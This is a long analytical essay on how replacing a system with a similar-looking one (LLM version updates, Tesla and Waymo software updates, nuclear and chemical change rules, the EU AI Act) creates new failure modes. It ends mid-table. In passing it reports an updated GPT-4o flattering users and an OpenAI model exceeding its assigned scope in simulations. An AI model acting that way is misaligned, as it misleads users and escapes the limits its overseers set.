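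Some of the flips are on easy questions. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, an older Qwen model gave the expected answer, "blue whale", while its successor chose the howler monkey. Another question was how much a teacher earns in a week from five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, if each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. The older model correctly answered $7,425. The newer one answered $2,925, the total if only one weekday's classes are counted.

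If new errors occurred mainly on questions that were difficult for the old model, users might already be checking the right places. Sheng and Lu tested this by measuring how well the old model's low confidence predicted a flip, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, the results for the five updates were between 0.74 and 0.84, so the old model's low confidence was a useful guide. On the smaller set of programming tasks, they were between 0.44 and 0.64, so a programmer who checked the new model's code mainly where the old model had low confidence would have had little or no advantage over checking at random.

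The new model's confidence is another possible guide. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that showing users an AI's confidence might help them decide when to trust it, but warned that the figures are often unreliable. In Sheng and Lu's multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence predicted flips well (0.82 to 0.85) among questions the old model had answered correctly. But in ordinary use nobody knows which questions those are, and when Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the result fell to 0.59 to 0.63.

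They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three examples they discuss, by 1.8 percentage points on a small set of programming tasks. It repaired some flips but also lost right answers that only the new model could produce.

The models in this study were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu switched off step-by-step reasoning in the one model that had it. Larger models' answers may flip less often. The answers came from standard tests graded by computer, so the study shows that failures occur in different places when a model changes, but not whether users overlook them.

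*The Impact of Backbone Evolution* found similar changes in a practical task. Some search engine developers use language models to judge whether a document is relevant to a query. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with version 3.5 and left the instructions unchanged, the rate of new errors was 4.8% with a set of instructions called UMBRELA and 11.5% with another called EXAM. So the same replacement can be more than twice as disruptive to one user as to another because of instructions written before the new model existed.

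Going back to the old model can cause more disruption than the update did. With the UMBRELA instructions, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct assessments, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. Much of this difference arises because Llama 3.1 made about 19% more correct assessments than Llama 3, as the two figures imply, and a user who returns to the older model gives up most of that gain. A company that plans to undo an update if something goes wrong therefore has to consider what its staff have come to rely on since the update.

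### Cars that change overnight

Bansal and colleagues mentioned Tesla's over-the-air updates, which reach the car wirelessly without a workshop visit, as a real case of the same problem. CSET points out in its report on automation bias that drivers sometimes learn about a new capability only from written notes and don't have to take a test. CSET also cites a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems, even potentially less capable ones.

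Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps it in its lane. The driver has to supervise both at all times. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined 956 reported crashes and found 467 that fitted its concerns. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides them into three groups:

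- In 211 crashes, the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, it left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

The last group is an example of mode confusion. If a driver turned the wheel far enough to override Autosteer, the steering assistance stopped but the cruise control continued. The car kept its speed, as it would with Autopilot fully on, so an inattentive driver could easily believe it was still steering.

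NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V838*, the recall covered every version of Autosteer up to the one that contained the remedy. The remedy was itself an over-the-air update, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

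| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers confuse the modes | An optional setting with which overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | More monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after repeated warnings |
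| Warnings are hard to notice | Larger text in a higher position, on two models |

The optional setting directly addresses the 111 crashes. With it on, the car slows more noticeably when it stops steering, so the driver can tell that something has changed. But on cars already on the road, the setting was off until the owner found it in a menu and turned it on, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. The setting could also create new confusion when drivers share a car. If one turns it on and another turns it off, the same movement of the wheel will have a different effect from one day to the next.

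By April 2024, NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update, including some from each of the three groups. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began. The agency opened a further inquiry, described in its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), partly because Tesla had released other updates that seemed related to the same crashes but had not included them in the recall.

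The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem. Judging whether it helped would require crash rates per mile with and without it, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) as remedied by the end of 2025. That figure does not show whether the update helped either, because a car counts as remedied once it has the software, whether or not its driver understands what changed. CSET notes that drivers could skip the written summary of the changes and that user videos suggest it was easy to ignore.

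The recall tried to add safeguards to a system that people already misused. Tesla's decision in mid-2021 to stop using radar and rely on cameras alone is a better parallel to the mine's new trucks. Drivers used the same functions, but the system behind them sensed the road differently.

Complaints about sudden braking on an empty road began to rise that November. Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the switch to cameras. Tesla released two updates in early 2022 that dealt with the braking, and reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the investigation in June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low.

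The number of complaints is only a rough guide to how often the cars braked, because complaints also rose with news coverage and the opening of the investigation. Surprise alone does not prove a fault either. In *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove 20 people along a Dutch motorway in a car that seemed to drive itself, and found that the car could surprise them even when it was working correctly. They also cite Banks and Stanton's argument that experienced users may be more prone to such surprises than novices because they have stronger mental models.

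Poor visibility has been a more serious problem. When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it sent cars software meant to detect when glare or other conditions impaired the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in cars using Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still needs a driver's supervision. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact.

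Tesla began work on an improved version in June 2024 and later estimated that it might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had sent it out or which cars had it. A person who borrowed or rented one of these cars would have little chance of knowing either.

The nine crashes show that a company can change a car's sensors and safeguards through software while the driver's task officially stays the same. Radar might not have prevented the crashes, and NHTSA did not report that any of the drivers was relying on experience with the older system.

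A driverless car's behaviour can mislead the people around it. In 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for school buses, as a careful driver would, but then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. This safety rule could override the one requiring cars to wait, because a stopped car could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off.

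Waymo issued a recall and corrected the software by 17 November 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases there since May, none causing injury. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations, including one in which the car moved off while a student was crossing the street.

A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This does not mean that the update made things worse, since the period after it was longer and schools were by then watching for violations. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. A child at a bus stop could not tell whether an approaching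 car had software that would keep it waiting. Cars that stop for a bus normally stay stopped, so seeing the car stop was misleading.

### Chatbots with a new model inside

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The name and the text box stayed the same, but the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

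In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance.

A compatibility score would probably have missed this too, since it compares right and wrong answers to test questions. A model can answer every test question correctly and still praise a user's bad business plan. People who had used GPT-4o to criticise their ideas were most at risk, because they had reason to trust its approval.

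Withdrawing the update restored the behaviour that users knew, but companies do not keep old models available forever. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, about two weeks after announcing the removal. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Those users could keep using the same application, but with a newer model.

Announcing a model's retirement is safer in one respect than updating it silently, because users know something has changed and can try their usual requests on the replacement before relying on it. But they can't learn from the announcement which of their own checks have become useless. A teacher who has learned that the old model invents book titles but handles dates well would need to test the new one on both.

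The difference between two versions can also matter more when the model acts on its own. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations with safety classifiers switched off, an OpenAI model exceeded its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. A company that had set an AI agent's permissions based on the older model's record would need to review them before switching, even if staff gave the new agent the same commands in the same window.

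## How rules decide whether a replacement counts as a change

Some safety rules require a company to review the hazards of a change before putting it into use, which engineers call *management of change*. But the company first has to decide whether it is making a change, and if it decides that it isn't, these rules don't require a review.

A replacement that looks and behaves like its predecessor can easily pass this screening. If the company asks only whether the new equipment does the same job or meets the same specification, it may correctly answer yes and never learn that the equipment fails differently.

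US rules on hazardous chemicals, nuclear plants and medical devices, and the EU's AI Act, use different wording to decide whether a replacement counts as a change. The changed product rule, which Boeing used for the 737 MAX, serves a similar purpose for aircraft. Not all of these rules apply to mines. The chemical rule covers sites with large quantities of dangerous substances, the nuclear rule covers licensed reactors, and the AI Act could cover some mining equipment sold in Europe. The autonomous haul truck is still a useful test of their wording.

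### A temporary pipe at Flixborough

In spring 1974, staff at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, found a crack in one reactor in a row of six. They removed the reactor and connected the ones on either side with a temporary pipe so that production could continue. Those two reactors were at different heights, so the pipe had to bend.

The staff checked that the pipe was wide enough for the flow. According to the official inquiry, nobody calculated the forces the pressure would create at the bends, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people.

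The pipe carried the flow in place of the missing reactor, but it could fail in a way the reactor could not. Flixborough became a standard argument for reviewing even temporary modifications. The accident involved neither automation nor a misled operator, so it supports only the claim that an unreviewed replacement can introduce a new hazard.

### Chemical plants: does it meet the specification?

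The US rule for chemical plants, the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. It exempts a *replacement in kind*, defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". The employer decides whether a replacement qualifies.

If it does not, the employer has to address five points before making the change:

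- the technical basis for it
- its impact on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time it will take
- who has to authorise it.

The point about operating procedures would make someone open the old manual. An exempt replacement avoids all five.

The exemption works well for repairs. If a crew replaces a worn pump with another of the same model, the hazards should stay the same. In *Controlling OSHA's Replacement In Kind*, a course for engineers, Weaver and Huang (2011) note that the US regulators for workplaces, nuclear plants and medical devices all use terms like "replacement in kind" when discussing repairs.

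The insurer AXA XL describes a replacement in kind as one that meets the original specifications "and so does not change the hazards in kind or degree". That conclusion holds only if the specifications cover everything that affects the hazards. A specification for a haul truck might give its payload, speed and braking distance. The engineers who wrote it probably would not have mentioned that someone in the cab would notice a rock or smell burning, because every truck had a driver then. AXA XL partly recognises this problem, warning that the decision also requires knowledge of "unstated but related factors".

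Other requirements in the rule could expose a mistaken exemption. The employer must certify every year that the operating procedures are current and accurate, and a team must update the hazard analysis at least every five years. But the new equipment might have been running for a long time by then.

### Nuclear plants: does it affect a design function?

Since 1962, the owners of US nuclear plants have been able to make certain changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (Federal Register, 1999). The current rule, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), is usually called 10 CFR 50.59.

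The plant's staff first screen a proposed change by asking whether it could adversely affect a *design function* (a job that the plant's safety report relies on a piece of equipment to do) or how the equipment or its operators perform or control that function. If so, they write an evaluation against eight criteria, and the owner needs the NRC's approval if the change meets any of them. For example, a change needs approval if it would more than minimally increase the frequency of a known accident or make possible "an accident of a different type". The owner makes these decisions and keeps a written record of the reasons, which NRC inspectors can check.

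In 1999, one criterion for requiring approval narrowed from a possible malfunction "of a different type" to one with "a different result". If the safety report already covers the loss of a pump, a new cause of that loss may make little difference to the plant. It can still matter to an operator, because the right response may depend on the cause. For example, a dispatcher who sees a stopped truck needs to know whether it stopped for a rock or lost its data link.

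The industry's main guide to digital equipment is the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020). It warns that even when one digital system replaces another, the two may not be equivalent, because their response times and failure modes can differ.

One of its examples concerns two water pumps, each with its own analog controller. The plant replaces the controllers with two digital ones that run identical software. Each new controller does the old one's job, but a single software fault could now disable both pumps. The change therefore fails the screen and needs an evaluation. (The evaluation may still conclude that such a fault is unlikely enough for the work to go ahead without the NRC's approval.)

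Under the guide, a replacement operator interface is more likely to pass if it resembles the old one. In another example, a plant replaces switches, lights and meters with touch screens that show the same information in the same arrangement. The operator now needs four actions instead of one to work a control. The change still passes the interface part of the screening because the operator can act in time and the safety report does not specify a number of steps or a response time. The change fails in a companion example where operators can rearrange the screens and hide some readings.

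To reach these results, a reviewer considers how the change affects an operator's ability to notice that something has happened, assess the situation, plan a response and carry it out. For the screens that copy the old layout, the guide treats assessment and planning as "not involved". That makes sense if only the display has changed, but if the equipment behind it also fails differently, an operator with the old mental model could read every value correctly and still misjudge the situation.

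NEI points out that each example addresses only one aspect of a change, and it lists greater difficulty in evaluating conditions as an adverse effect. A careful reviewer could therefore raise the problem. But the guide covers new software failures and the interface in separate parts, so a reviewer could easily miss a danger that arises from the two together.

According to a 2016 comment in the NRC's files, NEI's draft of the guide covered the physical properties of an interface but had no section on cognitive errors. The four tasks in the 2020 version partly address this objection.

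An industry guide from 2000 was stricter and automatically required an evaluation for every change to an operator's interface. A 2002 guide to digital upgrades dropped that requirement, and the 2020 guide does the same. The NRC's draft *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2020) accepts this for digital changes. The stricter rule would have required an evaluation of the touch screens, but it would not have applied to a new system behind an unchanged screen.

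### Medical devices: does it raise different questions?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices by comparing them with devices already on the market. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer has to show the FDA that its device is *substantially equivalent* to an existing one. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs significantly, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one and does not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".

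This wording covers more than function. The Therac-25 treated patients with radiation, as the Therac-20 did, but it relied on software where the older machine had independent protective circuits. A reviewer would have had good reason to conclude that this change raised different questions of safety.

When a manufacturer changes a device that the FDA has already cleared, the manufacturer itself makes the initial decision about whether it needs a new clearance. It needs one if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if the device's intended use changes in a major way.

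Manufacturers of AI devices may want to retrain their models often, so since December 2022 the law has let them submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes future changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and what effects it expects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

A plan can speed up improvements without abandoning review, but its value depends on its tests. The hypothetical readmission model that began making errors on elderly patients would pass a test of average accuracy but could fail one that also limited new errors in any age group. The manufacturer has to choose the tests before anyone knows where a retrained model will go wrong.

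### The EU AI Act: was the change planned?

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before a company sells a high-risk AI system, such as one for screening job applicants. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Sysart's advice to businesses summarises this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

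The provider, usually the developer, decides first whether a modification is substantial. If another company makes the modification, that company takes on the provider's responsibilities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Recital 128 of the EU AI Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that could require a new assessment. It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use, provided that the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. The recital refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, which seems broader than the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which requires that the change does affect compliance. Recitals only help to interpret a law, so a provider who relied on the definition would probably have the stronger case.

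Businesses have found the EU AI Act's test for substantial modification hard to apply. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that a group of companies that started complying early complained that the Act's description of the term is vague.

Measurement might help decide whether a replacement counts as a change. For general-purpose models, which have their own rules under the Act, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has explored ways to judge whether a modified model is different enough to count as new. One way is to compare individual answers from the old and new versions, much as the compatibility score does.

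Nobody knows how the test will work in practice, because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) marks the changes to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The final amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, so what counts as a change will matter for them too.

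### The haul truck under each rule

Suppose that each rule applied to the mine, and that its trucks' driving software counted as high-risk under the AI Act. The mine replaces its human-driven trucks with autonomous ones. A year later, the supplier installs a new version of the driving software, but the dispatcher's screen stays the same.

| Rule | Driven trucks become autonomous | The supplier updates the software |
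|---|---|---|
| US chemical plants | Probably caught, as a change to "technology" and "equipment" | Exempt if the mine decides that it "satisfies the design specification" |
| US nuclear plants | Caught, because software changes the "method of performing or controlling the function" | Caught if new failure modes or response times could harm a design function |
| US medical devices | Caught, because a truck without a driver raises "different questions of safety" | Caught if it could significantly affect safety, unless an accepted plan covers it |
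| EU AI Act | Caught as a new AI system, since the old trucks had none to modify | Caught if it was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose |

The move to autonomous trucks would probably count as a change under all four rules, although the chemical rule leaves some doubt. A reviewer who looked at the whole system would see that the data network and positioning equipment do not replace anything, so they cannot be replacements in kind, but one who compared only the old and new trucks might find that the new truck met every line of the old specification.

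The nuclear guidance is the clearest, because it lists a move from manual to automatic operation among the changes a reviewer should examine. The water pump example also applies, since a fault in shared software could affect the whole fleet. However, the nuclear screen relies on what the safety report already contains. If the mine had never recorded that drivers watch for rocks, the reviewer might not notice that this safeguard was gone.

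The software update is more likely to escape review because it could meet the old specification, fall within an accepted plan or seem too small to affect compliance. Even when a rule requires a review, the review may not cover the mine's own procedures. The medical and AI rules mainly cover the product and the instructions that come with it, so a regulator could thoroughly assess the autonomous truck while the mine's manual still contained a rest rule for drivers who are no longer there. This mine needs a requirement like the one in the chemical rule, which explicitly makes the employer consider operating procedures.

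### Why most replacements get no full review

Exemptions exist because large plants replace things constantly. AXA XL argues that without a way to screen out routine work, a management-of-change system would be "overtaxed and soon break down completely".

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) cites an estimate that each nuclear reactor's staff carry out about 475 screenings a year, which lead to about 5 full evaluations. If every screened change needed a full evaluation, the staff would have to write about 95 times as many, and they could end up reviewing a new control system as hurriedly as a new gasket.

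Reviews can also delay safer equipment. NEI notes that old components become obsolete and hard to replace, and that digital replacements may be more reliable. The audit describes a plant that wanted to install a flood outlet to reduce a flooding hazard. A full evaluation would only have left the plant exposed to flooding for longer. Its staff decided after screening that the outlet did not need one, and NRC inspectors later agreed.

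These are good reasons to have an exemption, but they don't show that "meets the specification" or "does the same job" is the right condition for it.

### How often screening goes wrong

Nobody seems to have measured how often screening wrongly lets a replacement through. The audit gives the number of screenings but no error rate. Only about 1% of screenings lead to an evaluation, and each site applies for roughly one licence amendment every ten years because of this rule alone. Either a large number of trivial changes or overly lenient reviewers could explain these figures.

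The NRC found inconsistencies in some owners' engineering evaluations when it inspected digital modifications, according to its 2020 draft guidance. In the audit, an inspector with more than ten years' experience reported having to check the original rulemaking documents to understand what "more than minimal" meant. The NRC also decided that from October 2016 it would stop reviewing the summaries that owners send every two years and rely on inspections of a sample of changes.

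The best-known case is the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, whose owner used the 50.59 process when it replaced the steam generators. A tube in one of the new generators leaked in January 2012, and the owner permanently closed the plant in 2013. The NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated how the NRC had overseen the use of the process, and the NRC responded with more training and better internal procedures. But one failure is not enough to estimate how often the process leads to errors, and a fuller review might not have found the design problem either.

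The audit's figures imply that US reactors screen out about 48,000 changes a year. If even 1% of those decisions were wrong, nearly 500 changes a year would miss an evaluation they needed. A regulator could estimate the error rate by fully evaluating a random sample of the screened-out changes. If it found no mistakes in a sample of 300, it could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

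### Adding failures and lost safeguards to the screen

A company could keep its exemption but also ask whether the replacement can fail in a way that the old system could not, and whether the old system or the people who ran it prevented or revealed any hazard that the replacement will not.

For a new pump of the same model, an engineer could answer no to both questions in a minute, so reviewers would not have to evaluate every repair. The Flixborough pipe would have needed a review because it could fail at the bends, and the autonomous truck would need one because the answer to both questions is yes.

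AI updates are harder because new versions of a model usually make some new mistakes, as the versions Sheng and Lu tested did. If every new error triggered a review, developers would have to review nearly every update. They would need a threshold, such as a limit on new errors in cases where users no longer check the answers.

A reviewer also can't list a failure that nobody has imagined. AECL did not know about the Therac-20's software bug, so a question about new failures might not have helped. But the company did know that it was leaving out hardware protections, and if asked about lost safeguards, it would have had to explain what would replace them. No known study has tested whether adding these questions makes screening more accurate.

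## Whether to keep, mark or break the likeness

Once a review finds that the new trucks can fail in ways the old ones could not, the mine has to decide what the dispatcher should see. It can keep the familiar screen, mark the difference on it, or make part of it unfamiliar.

### What a common interface is worth

A dispatcher who already knows the screen can find every command on her first day with the new trucks, and her training can concentrate on what has changed. In the text-editor studies, people who had learned one editor usually learned a similar one faster, even when the commands conflicted. Needless changes also slow people down. In Kershaw's typing study, swapping just two pairs of letters still had this effect on the third day.

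Airbus uses a common cockpit design across much of its range. Pilots qualified on one of these aircraft can qualify on another through a shortened course, and some fly two types in the same period. As with the MAX, the aim is to spare pilots from keeping track of which aircraft they are in. Airlines can count the training days this saves, but that number is a poor measure of safety. A regulator shortens a course when it believes two aircraft are alike, and with the MAX it did not know about an important difference.

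NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), a method for estimating how likely a nuclear plant's staff are to fail at a task, gives an idea of how much unlearning can increase errors. Analysts start from an error probability of 0.1 when people have to break away from a trained sequence that has become automatic, compared with 0.0001 for a simple action in a familiar situation. Few redesigns would make errors that likely for every command, but a mine should have a good reason before it moves any command.

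Keeping a familiar screen can mean keeping a poor design. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra on the data behind the NRC's method, describes an experiment in which nuclear plant operators checked the values of several readings. Their average error rate was 20% with conventional numeric displays and 11% with displays that also showed trends and ranges graphically. A mine that keeps its old screen because staff are used to it may miss a similar improvement.

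### A choice for each command

The mine can choose separately for each command whether to keep, mark or break the likeness, because some commands may work exactly as before while others have changed.

| | Keep | Mark | Break |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it fits | The command and its hazards are unchanged | The command is unchanged but the hazards differ | The same command now does something else |
| Example | Recording a delivered load | Sending a truck to a loading point | Stopping a truck |
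| What the dispatcher sees | No difference | The familiar command and symbol, with the truck's condition added | A new command with its own name, place and hand movement |
| Main drawback | A poor design may survive | She may stop noticing the mark | She loses some useful habits |

A designer could easily make the wrong choice about the stop command. When trucks had drivers, the command reached a person, who pulled over where it was safe. On an autonomous truck, the same button might halt the truck wherever it is, including on a blind bend. The label "stop" is still accurate, but the command no longer includes the driver's judgement. If the mine only marked the new trucks, the dispatcher could press the button out of habit before thinking about the mark.

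The best solution may be to make the command do what the dispatcher expects again. If engineers can program the truck to carry on to a safe place before it stops, the mine can leave the button alone. Otherwise the mine should remove the old button and put the new command somewhere else, under a name such as "halt here".

A habit of doing nothing is harder to deal with. The dispatcher has learned to wait when a truck slows, and waiting involves no button that the designer could move. But the screen can show why the truck slowed, with labels such as "Slow: obstacle" and "Slow: weak position signal". Otherwise she would assume from past experience that a driver had seen a rock.

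### Besnard and Cacitti's recommendations

After their steelworks experiment, Besnard and Cacitti advised designers to keep the link between each control and its effect stable. If designers cannot avoid changing a link, they should make the new interface look clearly different. Besnard and Cacitti also advised them not to rely on warnings to prevent errors, and to require an enabling action before a dangerous function can start.

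Stability and visible difference can conflict. A designer who cares most about stability will leave everything where it was, and any remaining difference will be hard to see, as it was at the steelworks. Putting visible difference first may lead a designer to change too much and make users lose habits that were still correct. Raissi and colleagues found that moving some items can also slow people on the items that stay in place.

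Designers can mostly resolve the conflict by separating what a command does from how the interface looks. A command that does the same thing as before stays in the same place, even if the screen carries a new mark. Only a command with a new effect needs a new place and appearance. Besnard and Cacitti's advice reasonably extends to marking a truck that obeys the same commands but fails differently, though their experiment did not test marks.

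The advice about warnings is based on errors that students made even though they knew the keys had been swapped. These errors show that a warning is not enough to prevent mistakes, though it may still reduce them.

CSET's 2024 report on automation bias advises companies to explain any departure from their design philosophy to existing users. A *design philosophy* is a manufacturer's approach to questions such as whether the pilot or the automation has the final say. Existing users need the explanation most because they have expectations that newcomers lack. The NRC's figures support this. If staff must unlearn a technique and apply one based on an opposing philosophy, NRC analysts start from a 5% chance that the staff will misunderstand the situation and another 5% chance that they will make the wrong decision.

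A mark on the screen means nothing to a dispatcher unless somebody has explained what it stands for. The explanation doesn't replace a visible difference, though, because she may hear it months before she needs it, while the mark is on the screen when the truck slows.

An *enabling action* is an extra step required to start a dangerous function, such as turning a key or holding down a second button. At the steelworks, this requirement could have prevented a button press made out of habit from having any effect. The mine might require the dispatcher to confirm that a zone is clear before an autonomous truck can enter it, since the truck has no driver to check.

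An enabling action can become a habit with practice, which weakens it as a safeguard. If the dispatcher confirms fifty clear zones a day, pressing "confirm" will become the last step of an automatic sequence, like the three-rule sequences in Woltz's puzzles. The mine should therefore reserve the step for rare and dangerous commands. It could also make the step depend on the situation, such as by asking her to enter the number of people in the zone instead of pressing the same key each time.

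A small study shows that people can conscientiously confirm a wrong action. In *InSight-R*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked six graduate students to look up readings on a nuclear plant simulator. The students marked each intended action on a card and ticked it off once they had carried it out. Nobody left out a step, but students took wrong actions on 12 of the routes through the screens. The study had no group without cards, so the cards may not explain the lack of omissions.

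### What a useful mark shows

Showing people more about an automated system can reduce their errors. Xing and colleagues describe an experiment by Trapsilawati and colleagues in which air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft with an automated adviser that was 80% reliable. With an extra display that made the adviser's behaviour easier to follow, the controllers' error rate fell from 11% to 6%, and their time fell from 7.8 seconds to 5.4.

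Two decades of research at the Halden Reactor Project, an international programme that tests nuclear control room crews in simulators, produced less consistent results. More transparent automation helped the crews in some scenarios and hindered them in others. The studies typically changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell why. Adding information does not always help, so a mine should be selective about what it marks.

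The simplest mark shows which system or version is active. It is useful in a mixed fleet, where the dispatcher needs to know whether a given truck has a driver. Once every truck is autonomous, an "autonomous" badge never changes, and she will probably stop noticing it within weeks. A version number helps on the morning after an update, particularly if it comes with a list of what now fails differently, but after that it goes unnoticed too. The mine could show the number prominently for the first few shifts and then move it to a menu where investigators can find it.

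A mark can also show which protections are missing. An autonomous truck permanently lacks a driver who could smell burning, and it may temporarily lose a sensor or its data link. Marking a permanent gap all the time is of little use because the mark looks the same every day. Permanent gaps belong in the mine's procedures, and on the screen only when the dispatcher gives a command that used to depend on the missing protection. Temporary gaps are worth showing whenever they occur.

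The screen should also distinguish "no fault found" from "not checking". A blank space where a warning would normally appear could reassure a dispatcher, just as the missing sensor alert could reassure a 737 MAX pilot. If a truck's obstacle sensor has stopped reporting, the truck's symbol should show this explicitly, such as with a hollow outline.

The third kind of mark appears when conditions fall outside the range in which the manufacturer tested the system, such as when dust is thicker than in any trial. Because it is usually off, it is the mark people are least likely to stop noticing, but false alarms can quickly make it useless. Suppose one trip in 1,000 leaves the tested range, and the mark appears on 95% of those trips but also on 5% of ordinary ones. Then only about one mark in 54 is genuine, and a dispatcher who learns to ignore it will nearly always be right. If the false alarm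 rate falls to 0.1%, about half of the marks are genuine.

A mark that fails to appear is also dangerous, because the dispatcher may assume that conditions are normal. Tesla's late or missing warnings about poor visibility created the same danger. Manufacturers can mark only the limits they know about, so they cannot mark where an AI model has begun to fail on a group of cases nobody tested separately.

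Operators' opinions on launch day are poor evidence of whether they will still notice a mark later. A mine could test this by simulating a lost data link during a practice session six months after the change and counting how many dispatchers respond.

### What the nuclear weights mean

The NRC's method offers a rough way to compare interface problems. It divides a task into noticing information, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, and coordinating with other teams. For each of these that the task involves, an analyst chooses a starting error probability, *P*₀, and then raises it using a *weight*, *w*, for each relevant weakness:

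*P* = *P*₀ × [1 + Σ(*w* − 1)].

A weight of 1 has no effect. Two weaknesses with weights of 3 and 1.5 raise the starting probability by a factor of 3.5, because the method adds their effects instead of multiplying them. The NRC has paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for this form of calculation.

| Weakness | What it makes harder | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| An indicator resembles others nearby | Noticing | 1.5 |
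| Nothing signals a technical difference from adjacent indicators | Noticing | 3 |
| Formats, units or symbols are inconsistent | Noticing | 5 |
| Operators cannot easily see how the system fails | Understanding | 2 |
| Displays need inconsistent interpretations | Understanding | 5.7 |
| A similar control is within reach | Acting | 1.2 |
| Labels on controls disagree with the documents | Acting | 5 |

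The table lists both likeness and unlikeness as weaknesses. Operators do worse when they can't tell two indicators apart, and also when two displays use different conventions. These findings are compatible, and they favour marking over a complete redesign. The mine should use the same units, symbols and layout for all its trucks, but make it easy to see which kind of truck each symbol represents.

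The weight of 3 applies to adjacent meters or indicators that an operator could confuse, and only to noticing information. It could fit a mixed fleet, where driven and autonomous trucks appear side by side on the screen. It does not measure the danger of putting a new system behind an old screen, where the dispatcher identifies the right symbol but misunderstands what it means.

A calculation for the dispatcher shows how much this distinction matters. Suppose a slow truck is easy to notice, with a starting probability of 0.0001 of missing it, but she has the wrong mental model, for which the NRC gives 0.026 for both understanding and deciding. Suppose too that the screen does not show which trucks are autonomous or how they fail.

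| What the mine changes | Fails to notice | Misunderstands | Decides wrongly | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
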